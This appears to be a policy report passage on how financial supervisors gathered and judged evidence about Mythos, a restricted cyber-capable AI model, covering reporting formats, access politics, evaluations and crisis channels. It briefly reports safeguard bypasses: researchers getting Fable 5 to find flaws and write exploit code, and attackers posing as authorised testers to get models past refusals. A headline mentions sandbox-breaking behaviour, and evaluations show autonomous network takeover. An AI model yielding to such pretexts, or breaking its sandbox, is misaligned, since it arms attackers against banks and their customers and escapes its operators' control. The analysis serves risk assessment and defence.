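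The Lexicon defines a cyber incident as an event that "adversely affects the cyber security of an information system", whether or not it was deliberate. A cyber threat is a circumstance that could exploit a weakness. By these definitions, the arrival of Mythos was not an incident, though attackers' access to such a model could be a threat. A bulletin like OSFI's fits the definition of a "cyber advisory", a notice about new developments in threats or software flaws.

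Some definitions could still be read in different ways. The Lexicon defines a "zero-day vulnerability" as a "previously unknown vulnerability" but does not specify who must be unaware of it. One authority might stop counting a flaw once Mythos has found it, while another might count it until the supplier knows. A request for "AI vulnerabilities" could cause more confusion, because a cybersecurity specialist would list software flaws and a financial stability specialist would list dependence on a few suppliers. The Lexicon also has no term for an AI model or for an attack that a model carries out by itself.

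The FSB's other tool is a common form for reporting incidents, the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025). It defines 87 pieces of information that a bank might give its authorities after an operational failure or cyberattack. Authorities can leave out 39 of them and still follow the format fully. They can also adopt only part of it, or none. The FSB does not collect the reports itself, and FIRE does not set which events banks must report or the deadlines for reporting them.

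The form has four groups of fields, as the BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) summarises. Some would be useful for Mythos even before an attack:

| Group | What a bank reports after an incident | Use before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting details | The bank, its country, a contact person and the authorities receiving the report | Usable as it stands |
| Incident details | What happened, when, how the bank discovered it, and whether the report is initial, intermediate or final | The discovery method could record who used the model, but there is no incident to date or describe |
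| Impact assessment | Severity, disrupted services, affected customers and transactions, and geographic spread | Only as an estimate of what an attack could disrupt |
| Incident closure | The cause, whether it came from inside the bank, a supplier or elsewhere, and the remedy | The supplier and the planned remedy would be useful, but there is no cause to report |

The form fits only partly because FIRE doesn't count something as an operational incident until it has had an adverse impact. Suppose a bank uses Mythos to find 40 flaws in its payments software and fixes them all before anyone exploits them. Other authorities would want to know, since their banks may run the same software, but the bank has no incident to report. FIRE also has no fields designed for the model version, the software the bank tested or how long the bank took to install each patch.

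The FSB has identified a type of reporting that comes closer, in which authorities ask firms for information to understand an incident that affects the whole sector. This type would still begin with an incident, and the first version of FIRE doesn't include it, covering only reports that firms start themselves. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review how FIRE is working, which would be an opportunity to add a short form for capabilities that have not yet caused harm.

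Industry may resist more fields. GFMA (2024), a trade association for large banks and securities firms, objected that the draft asked for the maximum value of some measures, which other reporting rules rarely did. It warned that such additions could make a common framework harder to achieve. That concern is reasonable for routine reporting, but for Mythos a bank's slowest patching time matters more than its average.

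FIRE does help with passing reports between authorities. When one authority forwards a bank's report to another, it can record itself as the sender, so the recipient knows the report did not come directly from the bank. The forwarding authority should have an agreement with the recipient, check that forwarding the report does not breach its other obligations, and tell the bank. The FSB (2025) changed the final version of FIRE partly to address banks' concerns about confidentiality and legal liability.

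For Mythos, the FSB could have kept FIRE's fields for the sender, the affected services and the supplier, and replaced the rest with a page of questions. Each answer would need a date and the model version, because a test of one version may reveal little about the next.

### Whether governments will share

Governments have good reasons to share information. Banks in different countries send payments to one another and rely on the same operating systems and cloud providers, so a country can suffer from weak defences elsewhere even if its own banks are well prepared. A supervisor who learns that a supplier is slow to release patches can help banks abroad prepare, with little harm to its own. IMF officials argued in May that "cyber risk does not respect borders" and that attackers might target poorer countries with weaker defences, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. They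 said the new models had turned cyber risk into a possible shock to the wider economy.

The same report found that some authorities doubted geopolitical tensions would allow a coordinated global response. It did not name or count these authorities or explain their reasoning, but the concern is easy to understand. American and Chinese officials both sit on the assessment committee, and their governments accuse each other of hacking. Neither would want to tell the other which of its payment systems are slowest to be patched. A government may also want to keep a newly found flaw secret so that its own intelligence agencies can use it.

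Rivalry should not stop members from exchanging general assessments, many of which they publish anyway, and the FSB does not need details of unfixed flaws. The difficult cases are in between, such as lists of shared suppliers and figures on patching speed. Members might share these only with countries they trust, in direct conversations like Macklem's with Powell. Smaller groups can speak more frankly, but they leave out countries that may run the same software.

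Unequal access to Mythos may have been a bigger obstacle in April than rivalry. American companies had most of the first-hand experience with the model, so American authorities were in the best position to learn about it and had the least to gain from asking others. Members without access could still offer something in return, because their supervisors could find out which suppliers their banks shared and how quickly those banks installed patches. The FSB should therefore have asked for these facts as well as for views on Mythos.

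### Signs that the exchange has failed

The clearest warning sign is that countries' answers cannot be compared. If one country counts every flaw that a model reports, another counts only confirmed flaws and a third describes its banks as "well prepared", the FSB cannot tell which financial system is more exposed. The Secretariat can catch this early by testing the questions on three or four members first.

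It should also count how many members contribute information and how many only receive it. Some imbalance is unavoidable when access to the model is so uneven, but if the same few authorities supply everything, they may start sharing their best information only with smaller groups. Unexplained blanks are another bad sign, as is a summary that arrives after national supervisors have issued their own advice.

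Even when an exchange is well attended, officials may hear a useful warning in Basel or Washington and never pass it to the people who run banks' systems. Brooks and colleagues feared this would happen with the Early Warning Exercise. The FSB could check by asking members a few weeks later whom they told and what those people did.

Finally, the Secretariat should trace the answers to their sources. If most of the answers ultimately come from Anthropic's publications, asking members more questions will not produce better evidence, and the FSB has to approach the company.

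## Getting information from Anthropic and access to the model

The FSB could ask Anthropic about Mythos but could not require an answer. By mid-May its chair had asked, and Anthropic had reportedly agreed to brief the members. The briefing would give officials from countries without access to the model a chance to question the people who built it.

### The briefing Bailey asked for

The Financial Times reported the plan on 18 May, in an article that The Irish Times carried. Two people familiar with the plan told the newspaper that Bailey had asked Anthropic to discuss Mythos's capabilities with FSB members. The audience would be leading finance ministries and central banks. The FSB and Anthropic declined to comment on their recent communication. Reuters said in a story carried by CNA that it could not immediately verify the report, and that neither the FSB nor Anthropic had immediately replied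 to it.

It is unclear what the briefing was meant to cover. Bailey reportedly asked for information on what the model could do, but the FT also described the subject as weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's cyber defences. The model's abilities were much easier to cover, because Anthropic could explain them from its own tests. To describe weaknesses in the financial system, it would have to know what banks and their suppliers had found in their own software and have their permission to share it.

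The public record does not show whether the briefing took place or, if it did, what Anthropic told the members. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*, suggests that it was under way, but the article says only that Anthropic was preparing for it. Reuters' report on Bailey's August letter to the G20 does not mention a briefing, but the FSB keeps its discussions confidential, so one could easily have taken place without being made public.

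Anthropic had received many requests for access or explanations from around the world, and had agreed to give high-level briefings to some organisations outside the United States, including the European Commission. A single briefing for the whole FSB would save the company from repeating itself and give every member the same account, as Macklem wanted. But no member would learn anything the briefing left out, and it would soon be out of date. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, three weeks after the FT's report.

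Another change reported on 18 May may have mattered as much. According to *Anthropic to Brief FSB on Mythos Cyber Risks*, from the news digest Particle, Anthropic's partners could now share details of flaws with other firms, regulators and the public if they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure. Earlier confidentiality limits had prevented this. If the digest is right, supervisors could then ask a bank with access to Mythos what it had found, without going through Anthropic.

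### Four ways to learn about a restricted model

An authority can ask the developer for a briefing, obtain a list of the flaws the model has found, read the results of an independent public evaluator, or run its own tests on the model.

| Method | Cost to the authority | Delay | What it can reveal | How the developer's interests may colour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing by the developer | A few hours of officials' time | Short once the developer agrees, but it can refuse | What the model can do, what the developer plans to release and how it sees the risk | The developer picks the examples and is describing its own product |
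| List of findings | Secure storage, and experts to interpret the list | Weeks or months if suppliers patch the flaws first | Which products had flaws and how serious they were | The developer and its partners choose what to scan, count and disclose |
| Independent public evaluator | Little for the reader, but a government has to fund a specialist team | Testing can start before release, though publication may take months | How models from different companies do on the same tests | The developer decides when evaluators get an unreleased model, and on what terms |
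| Direct testing | Staff time, usage fees and people to check the results | Months in spring 2026, possibly days or weeks by November | Whether the model finds flaws in the authority's own software, or in a bank's | The developer sets the terms of use and can withdraw access |

When a developer briefs an authority, calling its model dangerous also advertises how powerful the model is, but once a government threatens to restrict the model, the developer has a reason to play the danger down. In April Anthropic stressed how much Mythos could do. In June, when officials worried that users could get round the safeguards on a related model, it stressed that much weaker models could produce the same results. These statements concerned different models and could both be true, but an authority that heard only one would have a lopsided view.

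The totals in lists of findings can mislead, even though the lists look more objective. By 2 June Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The total does not show how many of these flaws are in software that banks use. It also depends on what the partners chose to scan, so it leaves out any flaws in a payments program that nobody has examined.

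A briefing from Anthropic would naturally concentrate on its own model, but an independent evaluator can cover other companies' models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Banks have to defend themselves against attackers using either model. AISI's tests include short technical tasks and longer exercises on practice networks called "cyber ranges". They give a fair comparison between models but cannot show whether a particular bank would withstand an attack.

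Direct testing is the only way to answer questions about a particular bank's software. The fees are modest. Mythos 5.2, released in November, costs $8 per million tokens (small chunks of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Reading 100 million tokens of code once would cost $800. A real search costs more because the model rereads the code and writes at length. The larger expense is probably paying staff to check the reported flaws and fix the real ones.

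Testing also means showing the developer sensitive code. Anthropic keeps many customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, though some customers qualify to have none kept. A central bank should settle which terms apply to it before it uploads any part of a payments system. India's securities regulator, SEBI, set up a task force in May to examine the risks of tools like Mythos, citing concerns about data confidentiality and the reliability of the models' output, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

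The FSB has little reason to run the model, because it has a small staff and no banking software to test. It would do better to get a briefing, compare it with an evaluator's results, and leave direct testing to national security agencies, banks and suppliers. At the briefing, members should ask which widely used financial software the partners have scanned, how many serious flaws are still unpatched, which member countries have nobody with access, and when the next model is due. Anthropic could answer most of these questions without describing any unfixed flaws.

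### Who had access between April and July

Anthropic later said that roughly 50 organisations had access in early April. In May, the FT gave a figure of about 40, most of them American.

Even American authorities did not get access automatically. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that some government agencies wanted the model and that the White House was discussing terms with Anthropic. The National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence, had it by about the end of the month. The Federal Reserve had helped to warn America's largest banks about Mythos, but it went without access for at least three months, according to CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), published in July. JPMorganChase had access during that time. The Fed declined to comment, and CNBC could not establish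 whether the central bank had since gained access.

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of around 120. An AFP story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report of 29 April that the White House opposed this. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* noted that an unnamed administration official had confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg. The FT reported that by 18 May Anthropic had agreed to the White House's request not to distribute the model more widely.

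Two weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number the White House had reportedly rejected. This brought the total to about 200. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close work with its partners, the security industry, software maintainers and the US government, but did not explain why the government's position had changed. The new members came from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that a person familiar with the matter named 14 of these countries to the FT, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. All 14 were on friendly terms with the United States. China and Saudi Arabia, which both have seats at the FSB, were not among those named.

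On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees too, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It said its other models were unaffected, which would include the original Mythos Preview.

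Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning of their report. Anthropic retrained the filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, when Anthropic was still working with it to restore Mythos 5 to its remaining partners, including those abroad. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

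A nationality rule is awkward for banks because their security teams often include citizens of several countries. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to check the nationality of staff who use AI models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

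### The case for and against wider access

Authorities and companies outside the United States argued that the restrictions left them less protected. According to Business Standard, this concern came up at the FSB's April meeting. Attackers can target banks in any country, but in April only defenders in a few countries could use the model to find their flaws first. Nasscom, India's technology trade association, reportedly told Anthropic that Indian companies should have access because they maintain code used worldwide. Bailey wrote in his August letter that supporting safe and responsible release of models "on a global basis" should be a priority, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

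Anthropic agreed that many more defenders would eventually need such models, and in June it put the number of organisations, researchers and maintainers in the hundreds of thousands. But it said that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A bank checking its own software can make the same request as a criminal who has stolen a copy of that software. Anthropic therefore wanted to add organisations in stages, starting with those whose software many others relied on, and only after each had met its security requirements.

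The White House also cited security, but it was concerned about computing capacity as well. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. This second concern is about who gets served first when capacity is short, not about arming attackers, so a foreign central bank could accept the security argument and still object to being made to wait because of limited capacity.

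Anthropic objected to the government's June order, complaining that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the flaws in question were minor and already known. It said that if every developer had to recall models over such narrow problems, almost all new releases would stop. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

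How much a country loses by being excluded depends on whose software its banks use. If an American partner finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and the supplier fixes it, a bank in Brazil gets the same patch as a bank in New York. But the Brazilian bank gets no such benefit for programs it wrote itself or bought from a local supplier outside the scheme. Foreign authorities therefore had a strong case for giving access to their national security agencies and main financial software suppliers, but a weaker one for giving it to every bank, because each extra user increases the risk that someone could misuse the model or steal a password for it.

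A nationality test does little to reduce that risk. The June order treated a foreign official with good security as a greater danger than a careless American user. Vetting each organisation's identity, purpose and security addresses the risk more directly, and Anthropic moved towards this over the following months.

### What changed by December

In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, and said partners would soon be able to build the model into their own defence tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which vets security professionals before giving them fuller use of its models. Anthropic says the program has had three levels of access since Mythos 5.1.

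On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which again share one underlying model. There are now three main ways to use it:

- **Fable 5.2** is available to the general public. It blocks high-risk security work such as writing exploits, and an older model answers those requests instead.
- **Claude Security** lets business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan scan their code with Mythos 5.2, even if they have not gone through verification.
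- **Mythos 5.2 itself** is open to organisations that pass verification, with permitted uses that depend on their level.

An organisation makes one application for all its staff, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days with a decision or a request for more information. In April a bank outside the chosen group had no comparable way to get access, but now it can apply or buy a product that uses the model. Access has spread to companies such as Data Ingenious, an Indian company that runs an email service, which announced in November that it had gained access to Mythos 5.2. It did not disclose its level of access or what it had run so far, so it is unclear how much it can do with the model.

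Attackers also have more options. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't block requests or withdraw access. On 16 October the research group Epoch AI estimated on its *Open-weight models* page that the best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed closed models by six to seven months on cyber tasks. Six to seven months earlier was mid-March to mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. By October, a model that anyone could download was therefore probably close in cyber ability to the one that had alarmed finance officials in the spring. The comparison is rough because Epoch's estimate uses a combined score, and two models with similar scores can have different strengths.

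A second Epoch report, published on 29 October, gives a better idea of the practical danger. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used that code to build working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Banks face a similar risk in the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its installation, and limiting access to Mythos does not shorten that gap.

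### Is unequal access still the main obstacle?

In June, the security newsletter Risky Business argued in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had already overtaken the dispute. This was premature, as AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested, released that month, performed about as well as Anthropic's models from November and February but was still behind Mythos Preview. By late October the newsletter's argument was much stronger for Mythos Preview, but not for the newest closed models, which Epoch estimated were still six to seven months ahead of open-weight models on cyber tasks.

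Lack of access to the model was probably the main obstacle to the FSB's gathering of information in April and May. Most members could not test the model or talk to many people who had. This was a smaller problem by December. Authorities in countries where Anthropic offers its models can use Fable 5.2 or apply for Mythos 5.2. Authorities elsewhere can run an open-weight model on their own computers, which also avoids sending confidential code to a foreign company. If an authority still knows little about what these models can do, the reason is more likely a lack of skilled staff than the lack of a model to test.

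Finding flaws is no longer the hardest part for banks. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and patching the large numbers of flaws that such models find. If a bank takes a month to install an urgent patch, access to Mythos 5.2 will mostly give it a longer list of flaws to fix. Anthropic benefits from this view because it shifts attention from who gets access to the model to what everyone else has to do. But the OSFI bulletin reached a similar conclusion about patching, and OSFI has no product to sell.

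Two inequalities remain. The first is that some countries learn about new models earlier than others. In June Anthropic promised designated US government partners expanded access to its most important new models before release, and staff to help test them. AISI and two other outside testers, METR and Frontier Design, examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before November. Most other countries learn what a new model can do only when it comes out, which leaves their supervisors no time to prepare banks. The FSB could ask developers to brief all its members shortly before each major release, without giving them the model.

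The second is control, because the American government cut off foreign users in June without notice and could do so again. A foreign bank that relies on Mythos for patching should therefore know how it would manage without it, as it would for a cloud provider. Open-weight models have an advantage here, whatever their quality, because neither the American government nor an AI company can switch one off once a bank has downloaded it.

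## Checking the evidence and judging how serious the risk is

Macklem said officials had to rank Mythos against private credit and the energy shock. To do that, the FSB needed to judge three claims: that the model can find and exploit software flaws, that attackers can use such a model against financial firms, and that an attack could spread into a financial crisis. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, a test on a practice network can show whether a model can break in, but not how depositors would react if a bank lost its records. By December 2026, the public evidence was strong for the model's abilities, patchy for attackers' use of them, and mostly theoretical for a resulting crisis.

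### Can Mythos find and exploit software flaws?

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November, covering Mythos and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
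| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The outside firms Anthropic engaged had reviewed only about one finding in six. They confirmed 94% of those, so the models are not simply inventing flaws. But Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, and the rest may be less reliable. The confirmed total also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Another 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without any independent check. Anthropic calls the confirmed total only a proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to appear. Maintainers had patched about 12% of what Anthropic had reported.

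The models' severity ratings are less trustworthy than their findings. In May, Anthropic said reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They found 1,587 to be real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094, or 62% of those checked. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger showed 202.

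AISI ran its own tests, so its results do not depend on Anthropic's counting. In one type of test, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also built a practice company network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

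AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, since with three successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some of the rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones may therefore be luck.

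These practice networks were easier targets than a bank. AISI gave Mythos network access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI's shorter tests, by contrast, had become too easy. On every attempt, Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more. Once every new model gets full marks, a test can't show how much better the latest one is. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), warns that supervisors who rely on such tests may underestimate the newest models.

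The evidence of a leap is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. For finding flaws, Epoch AI could not separate the model's skill from the money spent on running it. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and partners who searched more would have found more with an older model too. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

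The claim about the model's abilities therefore holds, especially for its ability to exploit flaws, even if the headline totals are higher than the number of dangerous flaws it has found.

### Have attackers used such models against financial firms?

Attackers have used AI tools against banks, but no public report shows that they used Mythos or that an AI-run attack has stopped a payment system.

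The best-documented case began in South Korea at the start of October. Seven financial firms, including three of the country's largest banks, reported thefts of data on more than 67,000 people. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reported that investigators found traces of ARTEX, an AI tool that searches networks for weak points, on a server the attackers had probably used. The thieves took names, incomes and loan limits, but the head of the country's financial regulator said there was no sign they had obtained data that would let them make payments. A government official thought it "highly likely" that the thieves had used ARTEX. However, Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported that the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks.

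The three large banks had together spent about $92 million on information security the year before. This spending did not protect them, because the attackers mostly avoided the banks' core networks and tried systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents. The case is good evidence that attackers can hit several financial firms within days through weaker connected systems, but it does not show that AI can break into the systems that move money.

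The FBI warned about ARTEX on 13 November. Attackers had used it since at least August against targets that included financial services, and sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026). ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Amazon's decoy systems recorded campaigns that stole access keys for commercial models and used them to pay for further searches. A developer that vets its customers can still end up serving criminals who have stolen a customer's key.

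Some of the larger numbers count attempted attacks, not successful break-ins. The FBI counted more than 2,250 organisations where one ARTEX campaign tried to sign in to Microsoft accounts. The security firm Straiker said AI agents had targeted more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. The attackers allegedly got past the models' safeguards by posing as authorised testers, and switched to ready-made attack code when a model refused. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* cautioned that the targeted organisations had not necessarily been breached and that nobody had independently verified the findings for all of them.

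The security company Recorded Future (2026) reported that most AI-assisted attacks in the first half of 2026 sped up familiar methods and did not run by themselves. That could change as freely downloadable models improve.

No attack using Mythos has been confirmed, but this is only weak reassurance, because victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used and banks have reasons to keep quiet about break-ins. However, a successful AI-run attack on a major payment system would probably have shown up in seven months of reports, because customers would have noticed the outage.

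### How a cyberattack could become a financial crisis

In May, the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) argued that cyber risk had become a potential "macro-financial shock", one that could hurt the financial system and the wider economy together. Like OSFI, the IMF feared that attackers could hit many banks at almost the same time, because banks share operating systems, cloud companies and payment networks. Energy and telecommunications companies rely on much of the same technology, so problems in those industries could also spread to banks.

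The IMF says that failures may be correlated. A bank can keep a second data centre in case it loses the first, but this does not help if both run the same flawed software. An attack that exploits such a shared flaw could turn into a financial crisis in several ways.

**Shared suppliers.** Adrian and colleagues distinguish between banks that use the same software and banks that depend on the same company to run a service for them. Banks in the second group may be unable to repair a fault themselves and have to wait for the supplier, and few could switch to another supplier in a day. Adrian and colleagues also note that authorities have few standard measures of this dependence, so they may discover how many banks share a supplier only when it fails.

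**Payment failure.** Banks fund many of their payments with money they expect to receive the same day. If a large bank cannot send payments, others run short and may delay their own. Some will have to borrow quickly or sell bonds, and if many sell at once, prices fall and firms that were not attacked also lose money. Adrian and colleagues cite the Bank of England's payment system fault in 2023 and the outage of the euro area's TARGET system in February 2025 as evidence that operational problems can spread to core markets. Both were technical faults, and neither caused a financial crisis, which suggests that the system can absorb a short outage.

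**Loss of confidence.** The UK government's National Risk Register describes a worst case in which an attack overwrites data in financial infrastructure and recovery takes years. Martin (2026) writes in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that people who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money in large numbers. A central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash, but a loan does not help establish which balances are correct. Fraud could make this worse because AI can produce convincing fake bank messages just when customers are looking for news.

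How long a disruption lasts and how many firms it hits probably matter more than how sophisticated the attack is. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities warned that disruption could spread to the wider system if it lasted several days or affected several institutions at once.

Banks' own precautions could add to the disruption. Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026) reported that the French bank BRED took its online banking and app offline after an attack on 1 December and began restoring them two days later. In PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026), ING's technology chief said his bank shuts systems down "at the first smell of something not being exactly right". He considers an intrusion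 worse than a few hours without a service. That is sensible for one bank, but if twenty banks shut down on the same morning because of the same flaw, their customers would lose service as the attackers intended.

Several things make a crisis less likely. In May the IMF acknowledged that the most capable models were not yet widely available and that specialised financial software was harder to attack than open-source code, though it expected both protections to erode quickly. Banks also had plenty of capital and cash. The IMF described how an AI-driven crisis could happen but did not estimate how likely one was, and no cyberattack has yet tested its argument.

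### A worked example of patching speed

All three claims depend partly on how quickly banks install patches. This invented example shows why a faster attacker changes the calculation.

A bank has 400 servers with the same flaw. It patches 20 servers a day, so it finishes on day 20. If attackers take 30 days to develop a working method of exploiting the flaw, they find no unpatched servers. If a model helps them do it in three days, 340 servers are still exposed at the end of day 3. Adding up the unpatched servers at the end of each day from day 3 to day 20 gives 3,060 "server-days" of exposure.

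The bank could instead patch 100 servers a day. But it would have less time to test each patch, and the share of patches that fail and disrupt a server might rise from 0.5% to 5%.

| If the attack method appears on day 3 | 20 servers a day | 100 servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Servers exposed at the end of day 3 | 340 | 100 |
| Day the bank finishes | 20 | 4 |
| Total exposure | 3,060 server-days | 100 server-days |
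| Failed patches | 2 | 20 |

The faster schedule removes 2,960 server-days of exposure but causes 18 more failed patches. If a break-in costs the bank 100 times as much as a failed patch, the faster schedule is worth it when an exposed server has more than about a 1 in 16,000 chance of a break-in each day. If attackers need 30 days, the bank gets the extra failures and no benefit.

Both situations occur in practice. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) studied 495 flaws that entered VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. The median time from publication to listing was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, too early for even the faster schedule to help.

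The example treats all servers as equal, although some are much easier to reach than others. If 40 of the 400 face the internet and the bank patches those first, even the slow schedule protects them by the end of day 2. The example also leaves out flaws that have no patch yet, barriers inside the network that stop an intruder from spreading, and the chance that one of the 20 failures affects a critical payments server. Server-days are a crude measure, because an attacker may need only one server for one hour. The example covers a single bank, whereas OSFI's warning was about many banks on similar schedules being exposed at once.

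### Is the alarm out of proportion?

Sceptics have a good case. On 22 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group met to discuss such models and declared the British financial industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group, convened by the Bank of England, includes the Bank itself and major financial institutions, which know far more about their defences than outside commentators do.

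The figures for actual attacks also looked reassuring. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI help, Garrity could confirm that attackers had exploited only 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Only one of the 14 came from Anthropic's work. The number of newly published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number exploited rose only 10%. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Martin reported in September that software companies were issuing more patches but nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the new flaws.

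The industry group's statement is the weakest part of this case. "Prepared" means little unless the group says what for. British banks might be ready for one bank's website to go down for a day but not for a cloud company to go down for a week. The group's members also had an interest in sounding calm, and they had only two weeks to assess a model that few of them could use.

Garrity's figures are better evidence, but they cover less than supervisors need to know. They include only flaws that defenders and researchers found and published, so a flaw that a criminal found using AI and kept secret would not be among the 1,061. His data also ends in June, when only selected organisations could use Mythos and its partners had published few of their findings. Garrity said the risk was not imaginary and that evidence of exploitation often arrives late.

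Schneier may be right about finding flaws, since Epoch AI's review found no clear leap in that ability. But the review found a clear leap in exploiting flaws, and it concluded that banks and everyone else would have to patch much faster if such models became widely available. By the autumn, models close to Mythos Preview's level were probably widely available.

The sceptics were right that the huge totals of flaws were a poor measure of the danger to banks, and there was no wave of attacks in the spring. But they have not shown that monthly patching is still safe. Preparing early also costs a bank much less than being unprepared for an attack, because faster patching and tested backups protect it against ordinary criminals too.

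### Ranking the risk against others

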